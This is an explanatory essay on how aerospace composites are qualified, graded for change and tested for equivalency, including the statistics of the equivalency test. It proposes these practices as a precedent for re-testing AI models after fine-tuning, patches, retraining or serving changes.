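# Process Specifications and Equivalency Testing as a Precedent for Re-qualifying Updated AI Models

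## Why a strength value holds for only one recipe, and what counts as an update to an AI model

Equivalency testing comes from aircraft engineering. Before a manufacturer builds aircraft parts from a carbon-fiber material, a long test program called qualification establishes how strong the material is. If the supplier later changes a production step, or a different company starts making the parts, a smaller program, the equivalency test, checks that the new material still matches the old. Developers of AI models also test a model before release, often at great expense, and then go on changing it: they train it further, correct faults that users report, or move it to other hardware. In both fields, someone has to decide how much of the original testing to repeat.

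The smaller test program often costs 10% to 15% as much as a new qualification, according to Ng and Tomblin (2017), who wrote the operating procedures of the National Center for Advanced Materials Performance (NCAMP), a US center that runs shared test programs for aircraft composites. The saving is legitimate only if the new material is the same as the old, which is hard to establish for composites because of how they acquire their strength.

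### How a carbon-fiber part is made

A carbon-fiber part usually starts as prepreg, a sheet or fabric of fibers that a supplier has already impregnated with resin, typically epoxy. The resin has not yet hardened and is perishable. *Guidelines for the Development of Process Specifications, Instructions, and Controls* (Bogucki, McCarvill and colleagues, 2003) describes how fabricators store and thaw prepreg. Most prepregs need storage at 0°F (about −18°C) or colder, where they keep for 6 to 18 months. Outside the freezer the resin keeps reacting, so the fabricator typically has 10 to 30 days to begin the final heating. A frozen roll stays sealed until it reaches room temperature, because condensation would otherwise wet the prepreg. Thawing a large roll can take more than six hours.

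Technicians then cut the prepreg into plies and stack them with the fibers of each ply running in a specified direction. They stack the plies on a tool, which is the plate or mold that gives the part its shape. They seal the stack in an airtight bag, draw a vacuum, and cure it by heating it in an oven or an autoclave (a pressurized oven). During the cure, the resin flows, the plies press together, and the resin reacts to form a hard solid that holds the fibers in place. The cure instructions set the heating rate, temperature, time, vacuum, pressure and cooling rate.

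Small departures from the process can weaken the part. In some resins, absorbed water slows the curing reaction. High humidity also makes prepreg stickier, and sticky plies trap air, which leaves pores in the finished laminate. Ng and Tomblin also mention the factory's elevation, which few people would think to record. Without an autoclave, only atmospheric pressure presses the bag against the plies during curing, and that pressure is lower in Denver than at sea level.

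According to Ng and Tomblin, the properties of metals generally depend less on processing than those of composites do, and the industry understands and controls the processes that do matter, such as heat treatment. Aluminum plate therefore arrives with its strength largely settled, whereas a company that buys prepreg has to finish making the material itself. *Quality System for the Manufacture of Composite Structures* (2010), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the properties of a composite as "manufactured into the structure".

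### What an allowable is

Engineers measure strength on coupons, which are small, simple specimens usually cut from flat panels. A machine pulls, compresses or shears the coupon until it breaks and records the stress. This stress varies from coupon to coupon because of cutting and testing, differences between cures, and differences between batches. *Material Qualification and Equivalency for Polymer Matrix Composite Material Systems* (Tomblin, Ng and Raju, 2001) defines a batch as a production run of prepreg from one batch of resin and one of fiber under one set of operating conditions. To capture this variation, the FAA's *Acceptance Guidance on Material Procurement and Process Specifications* (2003) asks for at least three batches in the first set of data, with the panels from each batch divided among at least two separate cures.

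Designers start from a strength value called an allowable. Statisticians set it below the average of these measurements, because roughly half of the material would be weaker than the average. They choose it so that a stated share of the material exceeds it, with stated confidence. At least 90% of the material exceeds a B-basis allowable and at least 99% exceeds an A-basis allowable, in both cases with 95% confidence. The 95% confidence means that if engineers repeated the tests and calculations many times with new coupons, about 95% of the B-basis values they computed would be at or below the strength that 90% of the material actually exceeds.

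A worked example from Tomblin and colleagues shows how much of a material's average strength a designer can count on. Their data include 18 compression coupons, from three batches, broken dry at room temperature. The mean strength was 98.19 ksi (thousands of pounds per square inch), and individual results ranged from 91.48 to 104.48 ksi. The B-basis value was 86.98 ksi, about 89% of the mean, and the A-basis value was 79.54 ksi, about 81%.

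The B-basis value is lower than all 18 measurements, partly because 18 coupons provide little information about the weakest tenth of all the material that a supplier will ever ship. The calculation also took its estimate of scatter from 60 coupons tested at several temperatures and moisture levels, and these varied more than the room-temperature group alone. The A-basis value is best treated as an illustration, since Tomblin and colleagues note that the number of coupons suited a B-basis calculation and recommend more for a robust A-basis value.

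US law requires values of this kind. The rule for transport aircraft, *Material strength properties and material design values* in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations), requires the 99% level where the failure of a single member would make a component lose its structural integrity. It also requires that the values rest on enough tests "of material meeting approved specifications". An allowable describes a population, and the specifications define which material belongs to it. The figure of 86.98 ksi therefore holds only for one resin in one fiber, made up and cured in one way, not for carbon fiber and epoxy in general. Ng and Tomblin warn that a departure from the original material specification may make the data and the allowables invalid.

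Even when an allowable is for the right material, designers adjust it for the layup, temperature and moisture of the actual structure before they use it. Tests on flat coupons can also miss faults that arise only in more complex shapes. Bogucki and colleagues describe materials that gave pore-free test panels but significant porosity in complex, contoured components.

### The controlling documents and the three test programs

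Since a strength value depends on the recipe, the industry records the recipe in three documents. The material specification defines the purchased prepreg, including its resin and fiber, and sets the property limits it must meet. The process specification defines how a fabricator lays up, bags and cures the prepreg. The process control document (PCD) is the supplier's recipe for making the prepreg, with its ingredients, their sources, the mixing steps and the limits on each. The PCD is usually confidential, though customers may review it.

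Many of the limits in the material specification come from tests on coupons made according to the process specification, so those limits are of little use to a fabricator who cures the material differently.

Three kinds of testing go with these documents. Qualification is the full program that first establishes the properties. In NCAMP's version, the same data are used to set both the allowables and the limits in the material specification. Equivalency is a smaller program for a new fabricator or a slightly changed process. The fabricator makes panels, generally from a single batch, and a statistical test compares their properties with the qualification data. Batch acceptance is routine quality control on incoming prepreg. It is meant to detect large variations in a material that is supposed to be unchanged, and Tomblin and colleagues allow no change of material or process under it. At this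 stage, the FAA does not accept the supplier's test report alone. It expects the buyer to test samples too, and lets the buyer reduce that testing, but not eliminate it, as confidence grows.

Passing the original qualification tests is not enough for a changed material to replace the old one. The FAA's *Composite Aircraft Structure* (2009) states that parts made from a changed material that passes may still fail to meet the engineering requirements of the certified structure. Engineers do not fully understand how the key parameters of a composite combine to govern its processing, so tests they chose with one material in mind may miss what matters in another. The scheme of fixed recipes and graded testing was developed for a material whose behavior its makers could not reliably predict from its ingredients, which makes it a more interesting precedent for AI than the practice for metals would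 be.

### What changes when an AI model changes

A large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots and coding agents, is at its core a set of numbers called weights, commonly billions of them. The weights determine how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Developers choose a network design, start with random weights, and run a training procedure that adjusts them little by little until the model predicts a very large body of text well. Further training on example conversations, tasks with checkable answers, and ratings of the model's replies turns this predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines certain requests. Developers control the data and the procedure closely, but they cannot predict from these in any detail how the finished model will behave, so they have to test it.

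Users reach the weights only through a serving stack. The stack consists of the hardware and software that run the model, the numerical precision of the arithmetic, the system prompt (standing instructions that an operator places before the user's text), and any filters that block particular inputs or outputs. An update is any change to a released model or to how it is served, and updates vary widely in what they alter.

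Fine-tuning continues the training of the released weights on new data, usually far less of it than the original training used. It may change all of the weights, or leave them fixed and train a small added set. The purpose is often narrow, such as better answers to legal questions, but fine-tuning can also change the model's answers about medicine, its code and its refusals, because the same weights produce them.

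A patch is a change meant to fix one known fault, by any method. The fault might be a phrasing that gets the model to answer requests it should decline. One developer might patch it with a short round of fine-tuning, another by editing a few weights directly, and a third by adding a rule to a filter without touching the weights. If a release note mentions only the fault, readers cannot tell which method the developer used.

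Retraining from scratch replaces all of the old weights, though the product may keep its name. Training starts again from random values, often with newer data or a revised procedure. Even if the data and procedure stay the same, a different random start or order of examples will generally lead to different weights.

A serving change alters how a model runs but not the training that produced its weights. For example, a developer may store the weights with fewer digits (quantization) so that the model costs less to run. The rounding slightly alters the model's probabilities. When two continuations are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. A new system prompt is also a serving change, and it can alter behavior much more because that is its purpose.

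Developers learn how a model behaves by running evaluations, which are sets of prompts or tasks together with a method of scoring what the model does with them. Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 harmful requests and it complies with 20. The 2% rate describes one set of weights, running on one serving stack, given those requests and scored by one method. It is an average, so it is more like the mean of 98.19 ksi than the allowable of 86.98 ksi. How well it predicts the model's behavior on other requests depends on how well the 1,000 represent what users will send. Developers cannot draw a random sample of future misuse, whereas composites engineers can at least cut coupons from the material that the production line delivers.

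When the developer updates the model, the 2% still describes the old version, which serves as the baseline for judging the new one. The developer can run every evaluation again or propose a reduced re-qualification, with fewer tests than the baseline needed, because the new version is close enough to the old. For composites, the case for closeness rests on a written recipe, limits on how far a change may go, and a statistical comparison with the original data. Whether AI can have something comparable depends on the conditions under which a developer, a customer or a regulator may rely on results from one version of a model when deciding whether to accept the next.

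## Aviation rules: fixing the recipe and grading changes to it

For years, an aircraft company could rely only on its own composite test results. Each company that wanted to build with a prepreg ran its own full qualification, kept the data private and wrote its own specification, even when a competitor had already qualified the same material. Ng and Tomblin add that the FAA often had to oversee these programs one by one, so it repeated work too. Designers who used metals could look up allowables in a shared handbook. Composites had a handbook too, but its older data lacked the material and processing records that certification requires.

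In 1995, NASA's Advanced General Aviation Transport Experiment (AGATE) began building a shared database with the FAA. Under its method, one program qualifies a material, and later users of the data run only an equivalency program. AGATE ended in 2001, but makers of small aircraft kept using the method, and in 2005 NASA established NCAMP to extend it to the rest of the aerospace industry. More than fifty qualification and equivalency programs used the AGATE process between 1995 and 2008, all under direct FAA oversight.

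*Acceptance of Composite Specifications and Design Values Developed using the NCAMP Process* (Freisthler, 2010), an FAA policy memorandum, sets out the agency's terms for accepting NCAMP's work. The FAA accepts data that NCAMP generates under its published procedures without further proof. A company that did not produce the original data must buy the material to NCAMP's specification and show through a limited test program that its materials, processes and controls are equivalent. It must also add whatever tests its design needs, because NCAMP's allowables cover only single plies and a limited set of laminates. The FAA, NASA and the armed services sit on a board that oversees NCAMP's procedures. Overseeing the procedures takes fewer people than following every program.

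Europe adopted nearly the same terms. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed them in a draft memorandum, *Composite Materials* (2013), and kept the right to review the data in each certification project. It called this position interim because American and European practice still differed, for instance in laboratories' test standards. A press release carried by AviationPros, *European Aviation Safety Agency Announces Acceptance of NCAMP Material Certification Process* (2014), announced the final version. In December 2025, EASA's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda* still showed the memorandum's first issue in force and a second in drafting.

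Both regulators generally accept a material as part of a particular aircraft rather than certifying it on its own. A shared database therefore saves an aircraft maker much of the basic testing, but a material in the database is not automatically approved for every use.

### A qualification program, step by step

Ng and Tomblin advise starting a qualification only when the material and its process are mature. For a new material, engineers typically first cure trial panels, about 3 by 4 feet, with difficult features of real parts such as curves, stiffeners and changes of thickness. They place temperature sensors at suspected hot and cold spots, then scan the panels and cut them up. These trials can reveal porosity in complex shapes that flat test panels may miss.

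NCAMP then drafts a test plan, a material specification and a process specification, usually by adapting documents from an earlier program. The supplier and the participating aircraft companies comment on the drafts. An engineering representative approved by these companies reviews the documents and recommends them, but cannot accept a test plan on their own. Every participant has to agree before NCAMP signs.

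At this stage, most limits in the material specification read "TBD" (to be determined) because they will come from the test results, and NCAMP stamps the document "FOR TEST USE ONLY". But the supplier must put its PCD under revision control before making any of the material for the tests, so the recipe is settled before anyone knows the results.

An aircraft company, a parts fabricator or the supplier makes the panels. An inspection representative checks them against the plan and the specifications, and may examine only a sample if the company's own inspections are sound. After an ultrasonic scan, the laboratory cuts the panels into coupons, and an inspection representative checks the coupons too. If someone finds a deviation, the engineering representative decides, with the aircraft companies if necessary, whether to use the pieces as they are or have them remade.

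The engineering representative typically watches at least one coupon break for each test method under each test condition, then accepts or rejects the data. NCAMP calculates the allowables and the specification limits. The supplier adds the limits to its PCD, and the aircraft companies review the PCD and audit the supplier again. NCAMP then releases the final specifications.

The representatives are less independent than their role suggests. They may work for the company whose panels or tests they check, if they are in a different department. The panel maker, the laboratory or the program's funder usually pays them. Ng and Tomblin require them to be impartial and free of undue pressure. Approval of the representatives by aircraft companies is probably the stronger safeguard, because those companies will later have to build with the material.

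### What an equivalency program repeats

An equivalency program keeps the original material and process specifications and usually needs only one new document, the equivalency test plan. It generally uses the same test methods as the original qualification. The fabricator that wants to use the data makes the panels, and inspection, witnessing and data acceptance follow the same steps as in the qualification. NCAMP then compares the new results with the qualification data instead of calculating new allowables.

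Ng and Tomblin give no breakdown of their 10% to 15% cost figure, but the number of batches explains part of the saving. A qualification data set typically comes from three or five batches, and an equivalency data set from one or two. If cost were proportional to the number of batches, going from five to one would leave 20% of the cost, and going from three to one would leave 33%. The rest of the saving probably comes from testing fewer properties and from reusing specifications and a PCD that the first program had to draft, review and audit.

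Even for a reduced plan, the fabricator and the certifying agency must examine how the new factory differs from the one that made the original panels, and decide whether the plan would reveal the effects of those differences. If a factory in Denver wants to use sea-level data for a material that cures without an autoclave, Ng and Tomblin require its plan to test for harm from the change in elevation. Air pressure in Denver is roughly a sixth lower than at sea level, so the fabricator would check for pores and test the strengths that pores reduce most, such as shear between plies. The change in elevation would matter much less for an autoclave-cured material, because the autoclave supplies several atmospheres of pressure.

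A fabricator also needs a baseline, which a public specification does not always include. SAE International's *AMS3960B Advanced Composites Prepreg* (2026), a specification for buying a class of carbon-fiber tape, contains no threshold values for equivalency.

NCAMP shares the qualification data but usually keeps equivalency reports confidential to the customer. Outsiders can therefore look up the baseline for a material, but not how later fabricators compared with it.

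### Five levels of change

Suppliers also change the material itself. The FAA's *Acceptance Guidance on Material Procurement and Process Specifications for Polymer Matrix Composite* (2003) describes some change as inevitable during a long production run, for economic reasons or because of events outside anyone's control. An ingredient may go off the market, or a supplier may move to another plant. Repeating the full qualification each time would be very expensive, and many changes are trivial.

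A set of FAA technical reports therefore grades changes by how much evidence they require. *Guidelines and Recommended Criteria for the Development of a Material Specification* (Ward, McCarvill and Tomblin, 2007) gives the grades for woven prepregs. Companion reports from 2003 and 2007 cover unidirectional tape, in which all the fibers run one way.

| Level | Examples | Testing | Role of existing users |
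|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Corrected typing error; supplier's new company name; another storage site with identical conditions | None | No notice |
| 1 | New backing paper; new packaging; another vendor for an identical raw material | Supplier's own tests, beyond routine batch acceptance | Receive notice; approve new backing paper |
| 2 | Second source of a similar raw material; additional similar equipment; new feedstock for a resin ingredient | Enough to show that the specification's requirements will not change | Receive notice and approve |
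| 3 | New manufacturing site; new cure cycle; new coating on the fibers; resin content changed by less than 2% by weight | Full equivalency program on at least one batch | Receive a test plan and approve |
| 4 | New resin composition; new type or maker of fiber; new weave; resin content changed by 2% or more by weight | New qualification under a new designation | Unaffected unless they choose to buy the new material |

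A change to the backing paper appears in the table because technicians peel that paper off each ply, and a different paper might leave residue or not peel off cleanly. Ward and colleagues warn that even two powders with the same chemistry can give resins with significantly different properties if their particles differ in size or shape. They recommend testing the old and new versions side by side for level 2 changes.

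The level depends on both the kind of change and the test results. A supplier can call a change level 1 only after its own tests have shown no effect. If tests of a level 3 change fail to show equivalency, the supplier must abandon the change or give the altered material a new designation, which normally means a new qualification.

Some changes, however, require a new qualification regardless of equivalency results. The FAA mentions four that should automatically lead to one: changes in resin composition, fiber type, fabric weave and fiber weight per unit area. As an example of the last, Ward and colleagues describe a fabric that goes from 145 to 190 grams of fiber per square meter, which makes each cured ply thicker. They also require a new qualification for a change of fiber manufacturer and for the addition of conductive fibers, which some aircraft need for lightning protection. These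 changes can alter the material or its processing so much that a small comparison with the old data would be weak evidence of equivalence.

The FAA acknowledges that the boundaries rest on experience and engineering judgment. Some are numerical. A change of fewer than 200 fibers per tow (the bundle of fibers from which a fabric is woven) is level 3, whereas a move from 3,000 fibers to 6,000 is level 4. Others are open to argument. Ward and colleagues place an alternate resin ingredient at level 3 and a change in resin composition at level 4, but a supplier could plausibly describe the same substitution either way. Ward and colleagues also concede that two materials will almost never have essentially identical averages and distributions for every property of interest, so engineers have to judge which differences matter.

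A series of small changes, each acceptable alone, could move a material away from its baseline. Ward and colleagues address this with extra tests at intervals, whether or not the supplier has reported a change. The supplier runs a wider set of tests on batches 4 to 15, on batches 45 and 75, and then on every thirtieth batch.

The results also add to the baseline data. An initial qualification may use only three batches, which may not represent full-scale production. The FAA notes that limits based on so few batches can lead to rejected batches and failed equivalency programs later. Recalculating the limits from more batches reduces that risk, but it could also absorb a slow decline into the baseline. Ward and colleagues' requirement that the supplier keep the original data permanently is therefore important.

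### Cases A, B and C

The FAA sorts changes differently in an appendix to *Composite Aircraft Structure*, its 2009 guidance on certifying these structures. The appendix starts with a part that the agency has already certified, and the manufacturer has to show that the part remains adequate after its material or process changes.

Case A covers changes to the resin or the fiber, even if only the surface treatment or sizing (a thin coating that helps the resin bond to the fiber) is new. The FAA also treats changes in weave, resin content and fiber weight as producing a different material.

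Case B covers the same resin and fiber combined differently. The supplier might install a different impregnating machine, license another company to make the prepreg, or coat the fibers with hot resin instead of running them through a bath of resin and solvent.

In Case C, the prepreg stays the same but the fabricator processes it differently. Examples include a new cure cycle, new tooling, a different way of preparing surfaces for bonding, and a different temperature or humidity in the room where technicians stack the plies.

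The FAA then asks whether the manufacturer intends to replicate the old material and process or to create something new. It calls replicas "identical" and new materials or processes "alternative". Case B changes are identical, Case A changes are alternative, and Case C changes may be either. If a Case C change could have major effects, tests on increasingly complex specimens determine which label applies.

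For an identical material, the manufacturer must show that the original design values remain valid, using statistical evidence that the key properties come from the same population as before. The calculations that predict failure should not need to change. In Case B, the purchasing specification should not need to change either. An alternative material needs new design values for all relevant properties. The manufacturer must also review its failure calculations and modify the specification or write a new one.

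These requirements apply even when the new material is stronger. The FAA's example is a move from first-generation to second-generation carbon fiber, which may raise tensile strength by more than 20%. Suppose the old acceptance limit was 90% of the old fiber's average strength, and the new fiber's average is 120% of the old one. A production fault could then weaken the new fiber by a quarter and it would still just pass, so the specification needs a higher limit.

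When a second company makes a fiber under license, the FAA classes it as an alternative rather than a replica "for the time being", even if the fiber has a reputation as an exact copy. The agency also advises against treating a new fiber as a smaller change than a new resin, or the reverse, because the composite's behavior may depend on the interface between fiber and resin, which either change can affect.

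The two schemes sometimes call for different testing after the same change. Ward and colleagues put a new sizing at level 3, where a full equivalency program may be enough, while the FAA's appendix puts it in Case A, which calls for new design values and tests of the structure. A change of less than 2% in resin content is also level 3, but the appendix lists changes in resin content under Case A with no lower limit. The schemes differ partly because Ward and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether a supplier may go on selling a prepreg under the same specification, and the FAA with whether a certified part is still safe. A supplier could therefore pass a level 3 program and still leave its customers with more testing to do.

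### Change control and secret recipes

*High Toughness and High Tensile Performance Epoxy Prepregs* (Tanoto and Lovingfoss, 2025), a current specification, shows how suppliers meet these rules in practice. It sets the requirements for Toray 3960, a family of carbon-fiber tapes and fabrics for structural aircraft parts. Toray must make the prepreg according to a PCD that NCAMP has approved. Before introducing a major change, Toray must send NCAMP a detailed description and a draft test plan to show that the prepreg's properties will stay the same. NCAMP grants permission through an Advance Change Notice.

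Tanoto and Lovingfoss generally treat levels 1 to 3 as major, although Ward and colleagues describe level 1 as minor. Another NCAMP guide, *Polyacrylonitrile-Based Carbon Fiber Process Control Document (PCD) Preparation and Maintenance Guide* (Ng and Tomblin, 2017), is more lenient and lets a fiber manufacturer decide whether to report a level 1 change. If the manufacturer has an internal review board, every member must first agree that the change could not affect the product. If any member disagrees, the change moves up to level 2, which requires NCAMP's approval.

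Specifications also change. When NCAMP revised the Toray document in March 2025, it extended the prepreg's storage life from 24 months to 36 and removed the word "unverified" from that requirement. It also began to allow more than one batch of resin in a batch of prepreg, which had previously needed permission in the PCD. Under Ng and Tomblin's general procedures, NCAMP's members get two to three weeks to comment on a revision and then vote on it. A revision needs at least three votes in favor for every one against. NCAMP can skip the vote for corrections of typing and calculation errors and for changes that a regulator requests to meet its rules.

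Change control has to work even when the people who rely on it may not know the recipe. Ng and Tomblin allow fiber manufacturers to replace ingredient names with codes and to express settings in an invented unit. For example, a manufacturer might write a furnace temperature as 100%, with a permitted range around it, so that a reviewer could see the setting had moved to 103% without learning the actual temperature. NCAMP staff may also audit the factory, and the manufacturer must be able to reconstruct its PCD as it stood at any point in the previous seven years.

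Ng and Tomblin warn that some combinations of settings yield poor carbon fiber even when each setting is within its limits, because the fiber's properties depend on its cumulative exposure to heat, chemicals and gases over the whole process. They therefore require manufacturers to aim for the target value of each setting, and allow another value within the permitted range only to compensate for these cumulative effects.

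### What equivalency cannot establish

Ng and Tomblin, like Tanoto and Lovingfoss, limit equivalency to "minor" changes. The word is confusing because level 3 changes, which Ward and colleagues call major, require a full equivalency program. Under the federal rules that Ward and colleagues cite, a change is major if it alters the allowables or acceptance limits, or could be expected to. Ng and Tomblin use "minor" in a different sense, apparently to mean that the material is still recognizably the same product, so the old data remain a sensible comparison. Making the same fiber at a new site can be a minor change in this sense, but substituting another fiber cannot.

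The restriction exists because an equivalency program measures so little. Testing one batch shows almost nothing about how much a material varies from batch to batch, so the comparison has to use that information from the original qualification. This is valid only if the new material varies in much the same way as the old. The process matters as well as the ingredients. In the procedures for a new defense program, NCAMP (2025) treats materials made to distinctly different process specifications as separate, each with its own data.

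The FAA warns that even repeating the entire original qualification would not be enough to show that a new material can replace the old one. One reason is that the new material may fail in a different way, which engineers' models are sometimes too imprecise to predict without extensive data. It might match the old material in every coupon test and then crack around a bolt hole or separate at a stiffener.

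Adhesive joints illustrate the problem. Manufacturers commonly test them by gluing two overlapping strips together and pulling them in opposite directions, which loads the adhesive in shear. If a technician prepares the surfaces badly, the adhesive may hold at first without bonding chemically, and then weaken with time and exposure to the environment. According to the FAA, shear tests do not reliably measure this loss of durability, and some form of peel test has proved better at showing whether the adhesive has bonded properly. A manufacturer that changed its surface preparation and repeated only the shear tests could pass them and still build joints that fail in service. The FAA traces many bond failures to invalid qualifications or poor production control.

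For this reason, the FAA asks for tests on a series of increasingly complex specimens, from coupons through joints and stiffened panels to whole components. How far up the series a manufacturer must go depends on the change and on the part's importance to safety. Coupons may be enough for a small adjustment to the cure cycle. A new tooling method may require the manufacturer to evaluate the component itself, inspect the first production parts more closely than usual and, if necessary, cut up a representative one. A component test may have only one test article, which is too few for a statistical comparison, so the FAA judges the result against the loads the design must withstand.

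## The equivalency test: its mathematics and its results in practice

Unlike whole components, coupons are cheap enough to test in the numbers a statistical comparison needs. Tomblin and colleagues wrote the procedure that NCAMP still follows in an updated form. They ask for at least eight coupons for each strength property and four for each stiffness property, typically divided between two cures. Engineers test some coupons dry at room temperature and others at 180°F (82°C) after they have absorbed moisture, since heat and water soften the resin.

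Some checks in the program need little statistical analysis. For example, engineers compare infrared spectra of the old and new prepreg. Every peak in the original spectrum must appear in the new one, and an unexplained extra peak leads to rejection because it may indicate contamination. Strength is harder to compare because two samples of the same material never give exactly the same results.

### The strength test

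The new sample passes if it meets two conditions:

- sample mean ≥ m − k₂·s
- lowest value in the sample ≥ m − k₁·s

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the baseline coupons. The multipliers k₁ and k₂ depend on the number of new coupons, n, and on the producer's risk, α, which is the probability that the test rejects unchanged material. Engineers normally set α at 5% for equivalency.

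The condition on the mean detects a general loss of strength. Tomblin and colleagues say they do not know why engineers originally chose the other condition, but they compare it to a check on scatter. A material may keep its average strength while becoming more variable, so that more of it is weak. Testing the standard deviation directly would take about 20 coupons or more, which is impractical for most programs.

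The statistician Mark Vangel published the derivation of the multipliers in 2002. *R/equiv.R*, part of the open-source statistics package cmstatr, implements the method and cites Vangel's finding that testing the mean and the lowest value is more powerful than testing the mean and the standard deviation. The derivation assumes that strengths follow a normal distribution and that m and s are exactly right for the baseline material. If the new material is the same, then:

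- probability of failing on the mean = Φ(−k₂√n)
- probability of failing on the lowest value = 1 − Φ(k₁)ⁿ

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean. The first formula contains √n because averaging n coupons reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √n. The second contains an nth power because the lowest value passes only if all n coupons pass.

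Vangel then required the two probabilities to be equal and the probability of failing either condition to be α. The second requirement is harder to calculate because the lowest value is also part of the mean, so the two failures tend to occur together, and adding their probabilities would count some samples twice. Vangel approximated the joint distribution, and the software searches numerically for the pair of multipliers that meets both requirements. For eight coupons and an α of 5%, k₂ is 0.679 and k₁ is 2.700. An unchanged material then has about a 2.7% chance of failing each condition and about a 0.5% chance of failing both.

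In an example from Tomblin and colleagues, the baseline coupons had a mean compressive strength of 58.76 ksi and a standard deviation of 4.56 ksi. Nine new coupons therefore needed a mean of at least 55.84 ksi and a lowest value of at least 46.26 ksi. The weakest coupon broke at 47.44 ksi, above the minimum, but the mean was only 51.76 ksi, so the material failed. The coupons from one cure averaged 49.4 ksi and those from the other 53.6 ksi, a difference that shows why the procedure uses two cures.

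Giving the two conditions equal chances of failure is a convention, and other pairs of limits would give the same α. Kloppenborg's *p-Values for Equivalency* describes software that uses this freedom to judge the two results together. In one example, the limits are 120 for the lowest value and 134 for the mean. A sample with a lowest value of 116 and a mean of 138 fails the ordinary test but passes the combined one, because its high mean makes up for the weak coupon. Kloppenborg warns that the combined test can accept a more variable material if its mean is high, or a weaker one if it varies very little.

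### Stiffness and the modified coefficient of variation

The strength test detects only losses, but the stiffness test rejects changes in either direction. A part that is stiffer than its designers assumed can draw load away from neighboring parts, which may overload the joints between them. The stiffness test is a standard two-sample t-test, which divides the difference between the two means by an estimate of how much that difference would vary by chance.

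Tomblin and colleagues compare six baseline coupons, whose stiffness averages 7.506 million pounds per square inch, with four new ones that average 7.833 million, or 4.4% more. The t-statistic is 1.90, within the permitted range of −2.31 to 2.31, so the material passes. If the t-test causes difficulties, they also accept a mean within 5% to 7% of the baseline. Unlike the t-test, this fallback sets a limit on how large a change is tolerable.

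Both tests depend on the baseline's scatter, which is often too small because the first few batches do not show all the variation of later production. NCAMP corrects for this with a modified coefficient of variation (CV), as Chavez-Salas (2025) explains in *7781 E765 Glass 293gsm Prepreg at 38% Equivalency Statistical Analysis Report*. The CV is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. The rule replaces a CV below 4% with 6%. It replaces a CV between 4% and 8% with half its value plus 4%, and leaves higher values unchanged.

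For example, a measured CV of 5.5% becomes 6.75%. The larger CV lowers the limits that a new sample must meet, but it also lowers the allowable that designers use. NCAMP uses the adjusted CV in an equivalency test when the allowables were also calculated with it. Without that condition, the adjustment would make the test easier to pass without lowering the allowables.

### How often a weaker material passes

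The documentation in *R/equiv.R* works through a case with a baseline mean of 100, a standard deviation of 5.5 and six new coupons. It sets α at 1%, the usual level for batch acceptance. With the modified CV, the standard deviation becomes 6.75, k₁ is 3.128 and k₂ is 1.044. The limits are:

- lowest value: 100 − 3.128 × 6.75 = 78.9
- mean: 100 − 1.044 × 6.75 = 92.95

Suppose the supplier's process has deteriorated and the true mean is now 93.25, one modified standard deviation below the baseline. The average of six coupons is about as likely to land above the true mean as below it. Because the limit of 92.95 is slightly below the true mean, the weaker material passes a little more than half the time.

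The equivalency setting is stricter, and with eight coupons and an α of 5%, the limits rise to 95.4 for the mean and 81.8 for the lowest value. The table gives the chance of passing for several true losses of strength, calculated from the normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6.75. The last column assumes that the fabricator may repeat a failed test once with new coupons.

| True mean | Batch acceptance (6 coupons, α = 1%) | Equivalency (8 coupons, α = 5%) | Equivalency with one retest |
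|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (unchanged) | 99% | 95% | 99.75% |
| 96.6 (half a standard deviation lower) | 89% | 66% | 88% |
| 93.25 (one standard deviation lower) | 53% | 17% | 31% |
| 89.9 (one and a half lower) | 13% | 1% | 2% |

The equivalency test is therefore good at detecting a 10% loss but poor at detecting a 3% loss. A pass means only that the results do not rule out an unchanged material, and they may be just as consistent with one that is several percent weaker. With fewer coupons, the limit on the mean has to be lower to keep α at 5%, so even larger losses can go unnoticed.

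The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a changed material. It depends on how much the material has changed, and it is highest for tiny differences, which hardly matter. Tomblin and colleagues call the usual definition misleading because the risk has no single value. They recommend testing more coupons than the minimum, which lowers the consumer's risk for any given loss without raising the producer's risk.

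Whether a 3% loss matters depends partly on the allowable. In Tomblin and colleagues' example of 18 compression coupons, the B-basis value was about 1.76 standard deviations below the mean. If strength is normally distributed, 90% of pieces exceed the value 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. So if the baseline estimates were exact, the true mean could fall by almost half a standard deviation before fewer than 90% of pieces exceeded the B-basis value. However, this margin is meant to cover errors in estimating the baseline, so designers cannot treat all of it as spare. A material whose mean had fallen by the full margin would still have about a two-in-three chance of passing the equivalency test.

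### Retests and many properties

Tomblin and colleagues allow one retest for each property. An unchanged material must then fail twice to be rejected, so the producer's risk drops from 5% to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The retest also raises a weaker material's probability of passing from p to 1 − (1 − p)². For a loss of one standard deviation, that probability rises from 17% to 31%.

These figures assume that the two tests are independent. New coupons cut from the same panels would share any fault that arose in the cure. Testing them would remove some of the error from cutting and testing, but would show little about whether the fabricator can cure the material consistently.

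The case for a retest is stronger when a program tests many properties. Chavez-Salas calculates that the chance of at least one false failure is 9.75% for two independent tests at 5% each, and 72% for 25 tests. For 40 tests, the chance is 87%, and an identical material would fail two of them on average. Requiring a first-time pass on every test would therefore reject most good fabricators. With one retest per property, the chance of a final false failure among the 40 drops to about 10%.

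NCAMP's reports usually count the failures instead. If 40 independent tests compare identical materials, five or more failures will occur less than 5% of the time, so five failures are evidence of a real difference. Chavez-Salas therefore accepts a few failures as long as none is severe. The 5% figure is only approximate, because several results may come from the same coupon and so are not independent. For example, one shear coupon provides a stiffness and two measures of strength, and a fault in the coupon can affect all three.

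Counting also treats the properties as interchangeable, although some matter more to the design. Tomblin and colleagues name tension, and compression under hot, wet conditions, among those that usually govern it. They want engineers to give those results more weight and consider the size of any discrepancy before rejecting a material.

### Tests that start from the opposite assumption

In the NCAMP report *A Comparison of Equivalence Criteria and Basis Values for HEXCEL 8552 IM7*, Clarkson (2013) criticizes the standard test for treating the materials as equivalent until the data show a difference. A fabricator that tests more coupons is more likely to detect a small difference, and then faces delays, more tests or lower allowables. Fabricators therefore have an incentive to test the fewest coupons permitted, which saves money and raises their chance of passing.

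A margin test reverses the burden of proof. The parties agree beforehand on the largest acceptable loss, which medical statisticians call the non-inferiority margin. The new material passes only if the data show, at a stated confidence level, that its loss is smaller than this margin. Developers can apply the same logic to an updated AI model.

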